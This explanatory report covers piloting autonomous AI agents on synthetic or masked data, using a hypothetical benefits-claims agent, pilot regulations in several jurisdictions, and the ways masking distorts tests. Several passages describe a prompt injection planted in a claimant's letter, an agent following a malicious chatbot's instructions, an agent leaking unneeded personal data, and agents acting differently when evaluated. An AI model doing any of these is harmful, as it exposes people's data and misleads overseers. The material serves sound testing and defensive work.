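# Testing autonomous AI systems on synthetic or masked data: what a pilot can show and what needs live testing

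## What a pilot on synthetic or masked data is

A pilot on synthetic or masked data is a trial of an AI system, limited in scale and time, before its owners put it to full use. The system works on invented records (synthetic data) or on real records with the sensitive parts replaced (masked data). It usually runs in a copy or imitation of the organisation's computer systems, where its actions should not affect anyone outside. Organisations test ordinary software in much the same way, but the results are harder to interpret when the software chooses its own actions, because the owners need to learn what it will choose as well as whether it works.

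### The system on trial

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Most of the software agents that organisations are now adopting combine a large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text, with programs that turn some of that text into actions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents by what they deliver, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by how they work, as models that direct their own process and use of tools. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. A surrounding program, called the harness, keeps the cycle going and executes the actions.

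A hypothetical benefits department wants an agent to handle claims. The agent reads the application and the attached payslips and medical letters, looks up the claimant's record, writes to the claimant for missing evidence, decides the claim and orders the payment. The department pilots it on 300 masked claims. If the pilot succeeds, the agent will handle 20,000 live claims a month, so the pilot is equivalent to 1.5 per cent of one month's work.

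An agent that goes wrong in such an office can do more harm than a chatbot, which only produces bad text. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) points out that an agent may leak private data, overwrite files, set off effects in other systems or make decisions that nobody authorised. Whether it can do these things depends on more than the model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks an agent down into its model, written instructions, memory, planning and tools, the protocols that connect it to those tools, and the controls and logs around the whole system. The framework also separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to proceed, which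 depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, if two claims agents run on the same model with the same instructions, but one can only read the payment ledger while the other can also write to it, only the second can pay the wrong person.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber security agencies, illustrates the same point with a different tool. In its scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to its file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A test of the model alone would probably have missed the fault, which lies in the permissions and the lack of a check on who was asking.

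The system also includes people. IMDA describes a range of arrangements, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and audits afterwards. An agent that needs approval for every action is not autonomous in the sense above. In the benefits office, an officer who reviews every payment over a certain sum helps make the agent safe. The claimant is also part of the system, and may send a photograph of somebody else's payslip when asked for their own. A pilot therefore tests one combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions, data and people. If the department changes the instructions or adds a tool after the pilot, the results describe the earlier system.

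### Real data and real effects

The production environment, or "live operation", is where a system's outputs affect real people, records or equipment. A non-production environment is a separate copy or imitation of it. Production data are the records the live service runs on. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *Sandbox Policy*, they include the contents of production databases, files that users upload, and configuration secrets such as passwords.

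Synthetic data are invented records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses the term fairly narrowly. ICO's *Synthetic data* describes an algorithm that learns the patterns and statistical properties of a real dataset and generates artificial records that reproduce them. The data are "fully" synthetic if the algorithm generates every variable, and "partially" synthetic if some real values remain. Other writers use the term more broadly. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) includes values that an expert fills in by hand and the output of simulators. A tester may also ask a language model to write a hundred plausible claims from a description.

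Masked data are made from real records. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Data Obfuscation Security Policy* defines masking as replacing sensitive values with fictional or scrambled ones that keep the original format. A masked claim has a false name and a false account number of the right length, but it may keep the untidy history of the real case, such as two part-time jobs, a gap and a late payslip.

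Whether the data are real is one question, and whether the actions have real effects is another. The phrase "live data" blurs them. The US tax agency, the IRS, defines data as live when a change to them changes production, so that a copy extracted for testing is no longer live. Yet the same guidance goes on to speak of "live" tax information in test environments, meaning just such copies. The two questions give four possible arrangements:

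| | Actions have no outside effect | Actions have real effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic or masked data** | The pilot: the agent decides 300 masked claims in a copy of the claims system, and its letters and payment orders go nowhere. | A test claim in connected systems: the claimant is fictional, but the agent's mail or payment tool still reaches the outside, and a real person may receive the letter. |
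| **Real data** | Shadow mode: the agent receives today's real claims while officers decide them, and the department records the agent's decisions without acting on them. | Live operation: the agent decides real claims, and claimants gain or lose money as a result. |

The combination of invented data and real effects is easy to overlook because everyone involved may think of the exercise as a test. Google and several Singapore government bodies came close to this combination in a trial that IMDA reports. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser sent prompts curated by the testers to real chatbots, some of them in staging environments. The testers also tested the case of a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions for the agent, and the agent sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses. If such an agent has an open internet connection, its visit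 to a web address is a real action wherever the prompts came from.

Using real data in a test is risky even if the test has no real effects. An isolated copy of the claims database cannot issue payments, but a thief can still read it, and the IRS warns that organisations often secure their test environments less well than their production systems. The Cabinet Office therefore requires staff to use synthetic or anonymised data in its sandboxes, and also forbids them to connect the sandboxes to any live system, service or network.

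### Why organisations begin with invented or masked records

Privacy is a major reason teams test on synthetic or masked data. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Using Live Data for Testing purposes* calls testing with live data generally bad practice and forbids it by default, partly because it is likely to breach data protection law. Real records are still very tempting because copies are already available, varied and plentiful, as New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner observes in *Testing systems with real data leads to breach*.

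Real records can be too few or too routine to make a good test. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) note in *SynAE* that an organisation's own data may be too sparse for thorough testing, especially before launch, when nobody has used the system. Generated records also cost less than collected ones. The ICO's *G7 DPAs' Emerging Technologies Working Group use case study* describes a hypothetical case, developed jointly by the G7 countries' data protection authorities, in which a health authority tests a small prototype of a planning system on synthetic prescriptions before using the system with real patients. The health authority deliberately makes rare but plausible situations more common than they are in real data, so that the prototype has to deal with them.

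Another reason for such a pilot is to avoid causing the harm under investigation. A department that wants to know whether its agent would mistakenly stop a disabled person's payments should not find out by letting that happen. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a study of test environments for AI, observes that a supervised field trial exposes a system to real operating conditions but brings direct harm and privacy risks. IMDA recommends a test environment that mirrors production as closely as possible, but tells organisations to weigh that realism against the danger of giving an agent powerful tools too early.

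These reasons for using substitute data conflict with the need for a realistic test. The Ministry of Justice wants test data with characteristics as close as possible to those of operational data, but the ICO warns that the more closely synthetic data mimic real data, the more likely they are to reveal someone's personal information. Some purposes have no adequate substitute. For example, the IRS accepts that a state cannot feasibly build dummy data for a search through all federal tax returns for people who failed to file state ones. Where a substitute does exist, its quality is often unknown because, according to Wang and colleagues, typical practice lacks systematic checks of synthetic records against real ones.

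### From the trial to live use

The benefits department might ask its pilot to support any of five safety claims:

- The agent can do the task, which means that it decides claims as a competent officer would under the rules.
- It keeps to its permissions. It opens only the records that a claim requires and orders no payment above its limit.
- It stops when told. If an officer halts it halfway through a claim, no further letter or payment goes out.
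- It does not leak data, whether to a stranger or into a document where the data have no business.
- It fails rarely enough. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the system does a specified harmful or forbidden thing, and at 20,000 claims a month a rate of one in a thousand means twenty such cases every month.

The Singapore trial tested for a similar kind of leak. One of the agent's jobs was to help citizens apply for social assistance, and the testers checked whether it would leave out personal details that the application did not need. In a significant number of cases, it included them. The agent's recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received.

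Correct decisions in the pilot are direct evidence that the agent can do the task, at least on claims like those in the pilot. The other four claims about the agent concern things that should happen rarely or never, and a pilot provides evidence about them only if those things had a chance to happen. For example, if nobody tried to halt the agent during the pilot, the department has learned nothing about whether it stops when told to.

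Even a well-designed pilot yields only observations about the pilot, but the department wants to draw a conclusion about next month's claims. Methodologists call the soundness of that inference external validity. When an agent scores well on a test, deployers "naturally assume it is ready", according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Singh and colleagues propose wording that makes the inference explicit. Testers state that a system showed a certain property over the cases they ran, in a given test environment, with given interventions and methods of measurement, and under stated assumptions. That result supports a claim about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify it. For the benefits agent, the property might be that it sent no letter to a wrong address in 300 masked claims, and the deployment claim might be that it will send hardly any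 in live use.

A little algebra shows what the assumptions have to deliver. Sort the claims into kinds, such as first applications, renewals and appeals. Let *wₖ* be the share of live claims that are of kind *k*, and *fₖ* the agent's failure rate on that kind in live operation. Let *vₖ* and *gₖ* be the corresponding share and failure rate in the pilot. Then:

live failure rate = Σ *wₖ fₖ*

pilot failure rate = Σ *vₖ gₖ*

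The pilot can stand in for live use if the shares match and the failure rates match, which comes down to three conditions.

The test cases must resemble live cases. Their coverage is the share of live situations that they represent. Including every kind of claim matters more than matching exact proportions, because a department that knows its live caseload can reweight the results but cannot correct for a kind of claim that the pilot left out. Suppose that a department receives 20,000 claims a month, that 2 per cent come from someone acting for a person who cannot manage their own affairs, and that the agent mishandles one in ten of these and no others. That makes 40 failures a month. A pilot without such claims will show none of these failures, even if the department repeats it with 3,000 claims chosen in the same way.

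The test environment must also resemble the live one in the ways that affect the agent's behaviour. This resemblance is called fidelity. If the copy of the records system always responds immediately, the pilot cannot show what the agent does when a live lookup times out and the claimant's income comes back blank.

The system must also behave the same in the pilot and in live use. Its behaviour will differ if the department swaps the model or widens the permissions in between. It may differ even if the department changes nothing, because agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. In that case *gₖ* differs from *fₖ* although the claims and the software are identical.

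Strength on one condition does not make up for weakness on another. Under a rule from Singh and colleagues, a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If the benefits department drew its 300 claims at random from the live caseload, but its copy of the claims system had no working mail tool, it would still know nothing about where the letters will go. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) treats live and controlled evaluation as complementary, since a sandbox may omit what happens in deployment, while a controlled test can compare every candidate system under the same conditions.

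## Which systems, data and uses are left out

Most government rules on automated decisions do not cover a pilot that uses masked claims in an isolated copy. They start to apply at some point between there and full live operation, and that point differs from one government to another. Where it falls affects safety, because it determines whether a system's owners need an impact assessment, the consent of the people involved or someone else's approval before a trial begins. Data protection law is separate and may apply to the records whatever the system does with them. Some systems and data are also unsuitable for this kind of trial for practical reasons, even where the law allows it.

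### Small live pilots in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions, or to help officers make them. These are decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a benefit claim. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the directive to systems in production, and defines production by its impact on real clients. A system that runs on sample data during development or testing is out of scope. So is one that a department explores in a sandbox without using the results in decisions about real clients. A small pilot is in scope once its outputs contribute to decisions that affect some clients, even if an officer makes the final decision.

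If the benefits department let its agent help to decide 300 real claims, it would have to comply with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before the system goes into production, and to notify clients before decisions are made. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) added that the department must publish the findings of the peer review, at least in summary, before launch.

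The Canadian exemption for testing covers only systems that a department uses solely for research and experimentation and does not intend to use to automate its operations. The masked benefits pilot does not qualify because it is preparation for automation. The guide requires departments to plan for compliance while they develop and test a system that will later come into scope. They should also test the system's basic functions and the safeguards identified in early privacy, security and impact assessments. In the benefits office, that could mean checking during the masked pilot that a disputed claim reaches an officer.

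US federal agencies work under a different rule, set out in the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Its strictest duties concern high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that decisions on critical federal benefits belong in this class. For high-impact uses, agencies must at least test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency that does not follow these practices must safely stop using the AI function.

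Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go forward, and there is a central record of the certification.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt into and out of the pilot, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

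The last condition narrows the exemption, because an agency must still offer appeals during a pilot if it practicably can. The memorandum does not define "practicable" or set numerical limits on a pilot's scale or duration. The condition on opting out is easier to apply to a chatbot, which people know they are using, than to an agent that decides claims in the background, which a claimant may never interact with.

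Canadian and American rules treat the same trial differently. If the trial uses 300 real claims, the Canadian directive applies because claimants could gain or lose money, but the American memorandum can exempt the agency from its minimum practices because the trial is small and short. The rules differ much less if the trial uses masked claims in an isolated copy, because the Canadian directive does not yet apply and the American practices have little to regulate when no real decision depends on the output.

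### The UK Cabinet Office's sandboxes and the EU's AI Act

The UK Cabinet Office does not allow live pilots in its sandboxes, which are temporary cloud environments where its technical staff build prototypes and experiment. Its policy bars staff from bringing in live, production-level or sensitive data, or any personally identifiable information, which it defines as data that can identify a specific individual. Sandboxes may not connect to live systems, services or networks. This keeps experimental code away from live services and stops a weakness in the sandbox from becoming a way into them. Every sandbox also has a spending cap and an expiry date. Before a project can move into production-level development, a Technical Design Authority reviews its architecture, security and risks, costs, and fit with the department's technology strategy. The review has no separate heading for how the system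 behaved in its trial, so the owners of an autonomous agent would have to make sure that someone checked this.

The EU's AI Act also exempts some testing. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The article gives no reason for this limit, but the reason may be that real-world tests, unlike simulations, have "subjects", the people who take part. Many of the conditions the Act attaches to real-world testing protect these subjects.

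Article 60 sets these conditions for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. It applies to tests outside a regulatory sandbox (in the EU, a scheme that an authority supervises). The provider (the organisation that develops the system or has it developed) must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. Where national law allows tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. Elsewhere the provider must wait for authorisation. The provider must also register the test, have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU, and agree on responsibilities with any organisation that will use the system during the test. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six months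 if it first notifies the authority and explains why.

Participants must give informed consent in advance, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. In law enforcement, if asking for consent would make the test impossible, the provider may go without it, but only if the test has no negative effect on the people concerned and their data are deleted afterwards. Qualified people must oversee the test, and participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. In the benefits office, an officer could restore a payment that the agent had wrongly stopped, but the claimant would still have gone weeks without it. The provider has to report serious incidents, suspend the test if it cannot mitigate them immediately, and pay for damage as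 ordinary liability law requires.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, made these tests available to more systems. Article 60 used to cover only the high-risk uses that the Act lists. It now also covers high-risk AI in products under a group of EU safety laws that includes the one on medical devices. For products under another group of laws, including those on motor vehicles and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests under their own frameworks. Those frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but they don't have to require that the system's decisions be reversible, probably because a collision can't be reversed.

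The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, and the wider testing rules apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the obligations for high-risk systems as the most consequential change. For now, organisations therefore have rules for testing whether a high-risk system meets requirements that do not yet apply to it.

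In shadow mode, the agent receives today's real claims but nobody acts on its decisions. This appears to be outside the Canadian directive, because the results play no part in decisions about clients. It is impossible in a Cabinet Office sandbox, which is not allowed to contain live data. It is less clear whether shadow mode counts as real-world testing under the EU's definition. The claims and working conditions are real, which suggests that it does, but the claimants are not affected and may not count as participants. A department in the EU would be wise to ask the authority before assuming that the exemption applies.

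These rules do not cover some systems at any stage, including full live use. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The American memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and the Canadian directive does not bind the armed forces or the Canada Revenue Agency.

### Do exemptions make trials safer?

The main argument for exempting trials is that assessment requirements could discourage them. The Canadian guide leaves research and experimentation out of scope so that the directive does not unduly burden researchers or discourage departments from exploring new technology. If a masked pilot required the same published assessment as a launch, a department in a hurry might skip the pilot or make it too small to reveal much. A pilot also supplies facts that an assessment needs. Under the American memorandum,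 an impact assessment must support the expected benefit with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, which an agency will struggle to provide if nobody has run the system.

This is a good argument for exempting masked trials, because a wrong decision in one harms no claimant. It is much weaker for live pilots. A claimant the agent wrongly refuses in a pilot of 300 loses as much as one it wrongly refuses after launch. A pilot exposes fewer people, which is an advantage, but it exposes them when the department knows least about the agent's faults. An exemption could also leave pilot claimants without the appeal that later claimants will have.

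The argument against exemptions is that an owner can describe ordinary use as a trial. If an American benefits agency gave its agent 5 per cent of 20,000 monthly claims for a year, the agent would decide 12,000 real claims. The agency could plausibly call this limited in scale and duration, and the four conditions do not stop it from starting another pilot afterwards.

Vought's memorandum also makes the pilot exemption easier to use than the alternative, a waiver. To waive a minimum practice, the chief AI officer must make a written determination based on a risk assessment of the specific system, certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification. The memorandum requires none of these steps for a pilot, so an agency that finds a practice inconvenient has a reason to call its use of the system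 a pilot. The officer who certifies the pilot is also responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency. None of this proves that agencies abuse the exemption, but outsiders would find it hard to count how many pilots have become permanent, because agencies don't have to publish summaries of pilot certifications.

Canada's approach closes this loophole, but the guide makes no allowance for the size of a live pilot, so a department that has done the preparation for 300 real claims has little legal incentive to stop there. The EU's conditions seem to handle both problems better. They permit a small live trial but limit it to a year at most, require consent and reversible decisions, and let an outside authority refuse it, although in countries with tacit approval a busy authority may let a plan through without reading it. Similarly, in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, a provider that follows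 its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to third parties. An exemption that depends on how the owner describes the project needs limits like these, unlike one that depends on whether anyone outside is affected, which is fairly hard to abuse.

### Why masked records may still be personal data

An exemption from AI rules does not release a pilot from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026) explains that the regulation's principles do not apply to anonymous information. Pseudonymised data lie between the two because they no longer name anyone directly, but someone with additional information, such as a key or the original file, can link them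 to a person again.

Masked data are often only pseudonymised. If the benefits department gives a claimant a false name but keeps the original claim on file, it can usually match the masked claim to the original by dates and amounts. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) sets out the legal test, which takes account of all the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including singling the person out. The department has such means in its own files, so the masked claim is still personal data when the department holds it. The claim might also fail the Cabinet Office's test for sandbox data.

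It is harder to say whether the same claim is still personal data when an outside company receives only the masked version. This question arose in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of the comments in pseudonymised form to Deloitte, an advisory company valuing the effects of the bank's resolution. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the General Court annulled its decision. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

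According to the court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person. If the masking effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. However, the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and the court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view. The SRB therefore had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court also held that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses them. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report notes that its recital on identifiability corresponds to one in the GDPR.

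By the same reasoning, if the benefits department sent 300 masked claims to the company that built its agent, the claims might be anonymous for the company but would still be personal data for the department. The department would have had to tell claimants about the recipient when it collected their data. Masking the records does not avoid this requirement, because anonymising personal data is itself processing under the GDPR, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) points out.

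The company could not assume that its data was anonymous either. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Lewis Silkin's *Schrodinger's data* (2026) summarises the draft's technical criteria: nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer something about the person from it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, according to *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* by Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen (2026). The system being piloted may be such an agent, and if it can search the web, it may be able to work out who a masked claimant is.

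The law may still change. The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October 2026. The European Commission had also put its own reading of the SRB ruling into a proposal to amend the GDPR, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council of the EU rejected that approach in a February 2026 document, according to *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026). In July, Roussanov and colleagues still described the definition as unsettled.

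### Systems and data without an adequate substitute

A trial on prepared records works much less well for a system that learns from its users than for one that reads records, makes decisions and stays the same afterwards. If the benefits agent keeps notes on how officers correct it and consults them when it decides later claims, the pilot tests it with the notes it has at the time. After six months of live use its notes will be different, and its decisions may be too. Testers cannot put the later notes into the test data, because they depend on how real officers respond to the agent. The agent's decisions can also change the records it sees later. If it refers more claims from one district to investigators, they will find more errors there, and the district will look riskier. The AI Act's provisions on bias single out systems whose outputs influence later inputs. A review of changes may miss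 gradual learning, because the Canadian guide does not treat retraining a model as a significant modification unless it significantly affects what the system can do.

Records are also a poor test of systems whose danger is physical. The American memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it controls movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people. A car's video recordings, with faces blurred to protect pedestrians' privacy, cannot show whether the car would have stopped in time if it had braked later. Engineers can simulate the car and the road, but then the result depends on the simulator's physics, and the privacy of the records is irrelevant. Similarly, a hospital can compare a system's recommended doses with those in masked records, but it cannot learn from the records how a patient would have responded to a dose that no doctor gave.

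Some data are too sensitive or too scarce to mask. Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026) discusses the EDPB's criterion of record isolation, which is hardest to meet for rare or very detailed records. A claimant with an uncommon disease, two adopted children and a former career at sea may be recognisable without a name. The department could change these details, but the agent would then face an easier and more ordinary claim. If the department has only ever received four claims of a certain kind, it has too few similar records to conceal whose claim is whose, and a program that generates synthetic claims has very little to learn from.

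Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of especially sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do so effectively. The organisation must strictly control access to the data, share them with no other party, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Omnibus extended this permission, previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, to the organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. Article 59 has a comparable rule for certain public-interest projects in regulatory sandboxes. The benefits department might need Article 4a to find out whether its agent refuses disabled people more often than others, because the masking may have removed or altered the details that show who is disabled.

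## What masking and synthesis do to the data

Masking can remove more from a claim than the claimant's identity. Suppose Rosa Lind applies to the benefits department in April 2026 for a payment open only to people under 66 with savings below £16,000. She has £15,900, but she turned 66 in March. She has also applied a second time from another address. Her file includes a letter, supposedly from her employer, that contains an instruction for any AI assistant to email the whole file to a private address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants where an agent will read it. A good agent would notice the double application, refuse the claim because of her age and ignore the planted instruction.

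Rosa's claim would make a good test case, but after masking it might look like this:

| Detail | Real claim | Masked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Rosa Lind on both applications | Anna Field on one, Joan Marsh on the other |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1960 | 20 March 1961 |
| Savings | £15,900 | £15,000 to £19,999 |
| Sentence in the employer's letter | Tells the AI assistant to email the file to a private address | "[REDACTED]" |

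### Redaction and replacement

Redaction deletes a detail or replaces it with a fixed marker. The rest of the document is unchanged, so a pilot can still show whether the agent finds the right form and follows the right procedure. But redaction can spoil a test of whether the agent resists planted instructions. A program that looks for contact details would delete the attacker's email address from Rosa's letter, and a stricter one would delete the whole sentence. Either way, the agent sends nothing, and the department doesn't learn whether the agent would have obeyed the original instruction.

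Masking can remove some or all of the free text in hospital records. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) ran two programs over the free text of American hospital records and put three underscores in place of anything that either program flagged. Two programs catch more identifying details than one, but they also delete more harmless text. For *RMS*, a system that monitors breathing in intensive care, researchers removed free text altogether. The benefits department can repair its test by planting a new instruction in the letter after redaction, with an email address that the department controls.

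Redaction also makes some tasks harder. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of masking on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. On a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles, the model scored 0.70 with a consistent placeholder for each name, 0.58 with category labels such as "[CITY]" for "London", and 0.52 with "[REDACTED]". Telling the model that the text was anonymised did not help. In another example, a model correctly worked out that the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40, but concluded that it had fallen when placeholders replaced the two amounts. Newer models may do better than those in the study, which are about two years old, but no model can compare amounts that are missing from its input. If the benefits agent miscalculates a masked claim, the masking may be the cause.

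Masking can also raise a model's score. On a test of common misconceptions, one of the models scored 0.70 on the original questions and 0.78 on the masked ones. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the names had led it to repeat false associations. A masked pilot may therefore overstate or understate how often an agent fails, and the department cannot tell which without some unmasked cases for comparison.

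Replacement puts a false value where the real one was. *Pseudonymisation Policies* distinguishes deterministic replacement, which gives a person the same false name everywhere, from fully randomised replacement, which gives a new one at every occurrence. An intermediate policy varies the name within a dataset but reuses the same series of names in every dataset. Deterministic replacement preserves the links between records, which the agent needs to detect a double claim. Randomised replacement destroys these links, so if Rosa becomes Anna Field on one application and Joan Marsh on the other, the agent can approve both without appearing to make a mistake.

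Some tools break these links on purpose. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software for preparing training data, which keeps false names consistent within a record but assigns new ones in the next, so that nobody can link the two records. This suits training data, where the links seldom matter, but it would be a poor default for testing a benefits agent. Even a tool that keeps names consistent across records can fail if it matches only exact spellings. It may give "Rosa Lind" and "R. Lind" different false names, which removes the kind of untidy duplicate that an agent most needs to be tested on before it goes live.

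Privacy is the reason for breaking the links. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that AI agents could identify people by combining individually harmless clues with outside information, and that safeguards against this could also make the agents worse at legitimate tasks. Using the same false name for someone throughout the data keeps such clues together. The department could reasonably accept this risk inside its own secure systems but not when it sends the claims to an outside company.

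Shuffling is a more drastic form of replacement. *EHRSQL* (2023), which tests how well programs turn questions into database queries, shuffled diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results among patients to protect their privacy. The overall mix of values stays realistic, but a patient can end up with a drug for somebody else's disease. This does little harm to a test of query writing, but it would ruin a test of whether an agent notices contradictions, because shuffling creates false contradictions and breaks up real ones.

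### Dates, ranges and samples

Date shifting usually moves all of a person's dates by the same random amount. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, which describes an earlier version of the hospital database, reports that the shifted dates fall between 2100 and 2200. The shift preserves the intervals between a patient's events, the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season.

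If the department moves all of Rosa's dates forward by 371 days, she is still 66 on the day she applies. But if the agent takes the current date from the computer's clock, which still shows April 2026, it sees a woman born on 20 March 1961, calculates that she is 65 and approves the claim. The pilot records a failure that would not happen in live operation. If the department moved the dates backward instead, the agent might correctly refuse someone for the wrong reason. Any rule with a fixed date, such as a transitional payment for people born before 1961, has the same problem. The department could set the test system's clock to match the shifted dates, but only if it uses one shift for everybody.

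Very old people need separate treatment when data is masked because few others share their age. In MIMIC-III, patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old. *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning*, which used the later version of the database, could include only patients under 90 for a similar reason. A benefits pilot that masked ages this way could not show how the agent treats the oldest claimants.

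Shifting each person's dates by a different amount also destroys the order of events between people. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* points out that researchers can no longer study what happens to waiting patients on a busy day. In the benefits office, fifty claims that arrived in one afternoon with the same forged letter would be scattered over many years, and the agent could not notice the pattern.

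*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured what such a test can miss. Researchers who used MIMIC-III normally mixed all the years together because they did not know the real ones. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years, trained models on earlier records and tested them on later ones. The hospital had changed its record-keeping software in 2008, which moved heart rate, for example, from item 211 to item 220045. One model's score for predicting deaths fell by 0.29, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It fell by only 0.06 when experts had grouped the items by medical meaning, so the fault was fixable, but nobody could have found it in the date-shifted data. MIMIC-IV now gives an approximate three-year period for each patient, so researchers can study changes over time without knowing exact dates.

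Coarsening replaces an exact value with a range or a broader category. The RMS researchers grouped ages, heights and weights in steps of five and put everyone aged 90 or over together. This preserves the general distribution but prevents tests of limits that fall inside a range. If the agent knows only that Rosa has between £15,000 and £19,999, it cannot tell whether she is below £16,000. The department could end one range at £16,000, which would settle her eligibility but still hide how close she was to the limit. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a compromise for medical notes that keeps ages in whole years for older patients and in finer units for young children and babies.

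Coarsening can also remove the variation that would expose an agent's errors. The RMS researchers converted all measurements to the most recent unit, because an old unit could reveal when a patient was in hospital. If the benefits department converted all wages to monthly amounts for a similar reason, it could not test whether its agent mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay.

Sampling protects people by leaving most of them out. A random sample roughly preserves the proportions of common kinds of claim, but it loses rare kinds and links between records. If the department draws 300 of its 20,000 monthly claims at random, the chance that it draws both of Rosa's is about one in 4,500. A kind of claim that occurs twenty times a month has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. The department can keep each person's claims together by sampling people instead of claims. It can also include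 rare kinds by taking a minimum number of each, but only if it knows those kinds exist.

### Three ways to invent a claim

If masking damages Rosa's claim too much, the department can invent one like it. The simplest way is to write rules for a program that picks a birth date, an employer and a wage, then prints a payslip that matches them. Because the programmer knows the correct decision, the department can check the agent's answers automatically. Rules are also useful for testing limits, since they can produce one claimant a day short of 66 and another a day past it.

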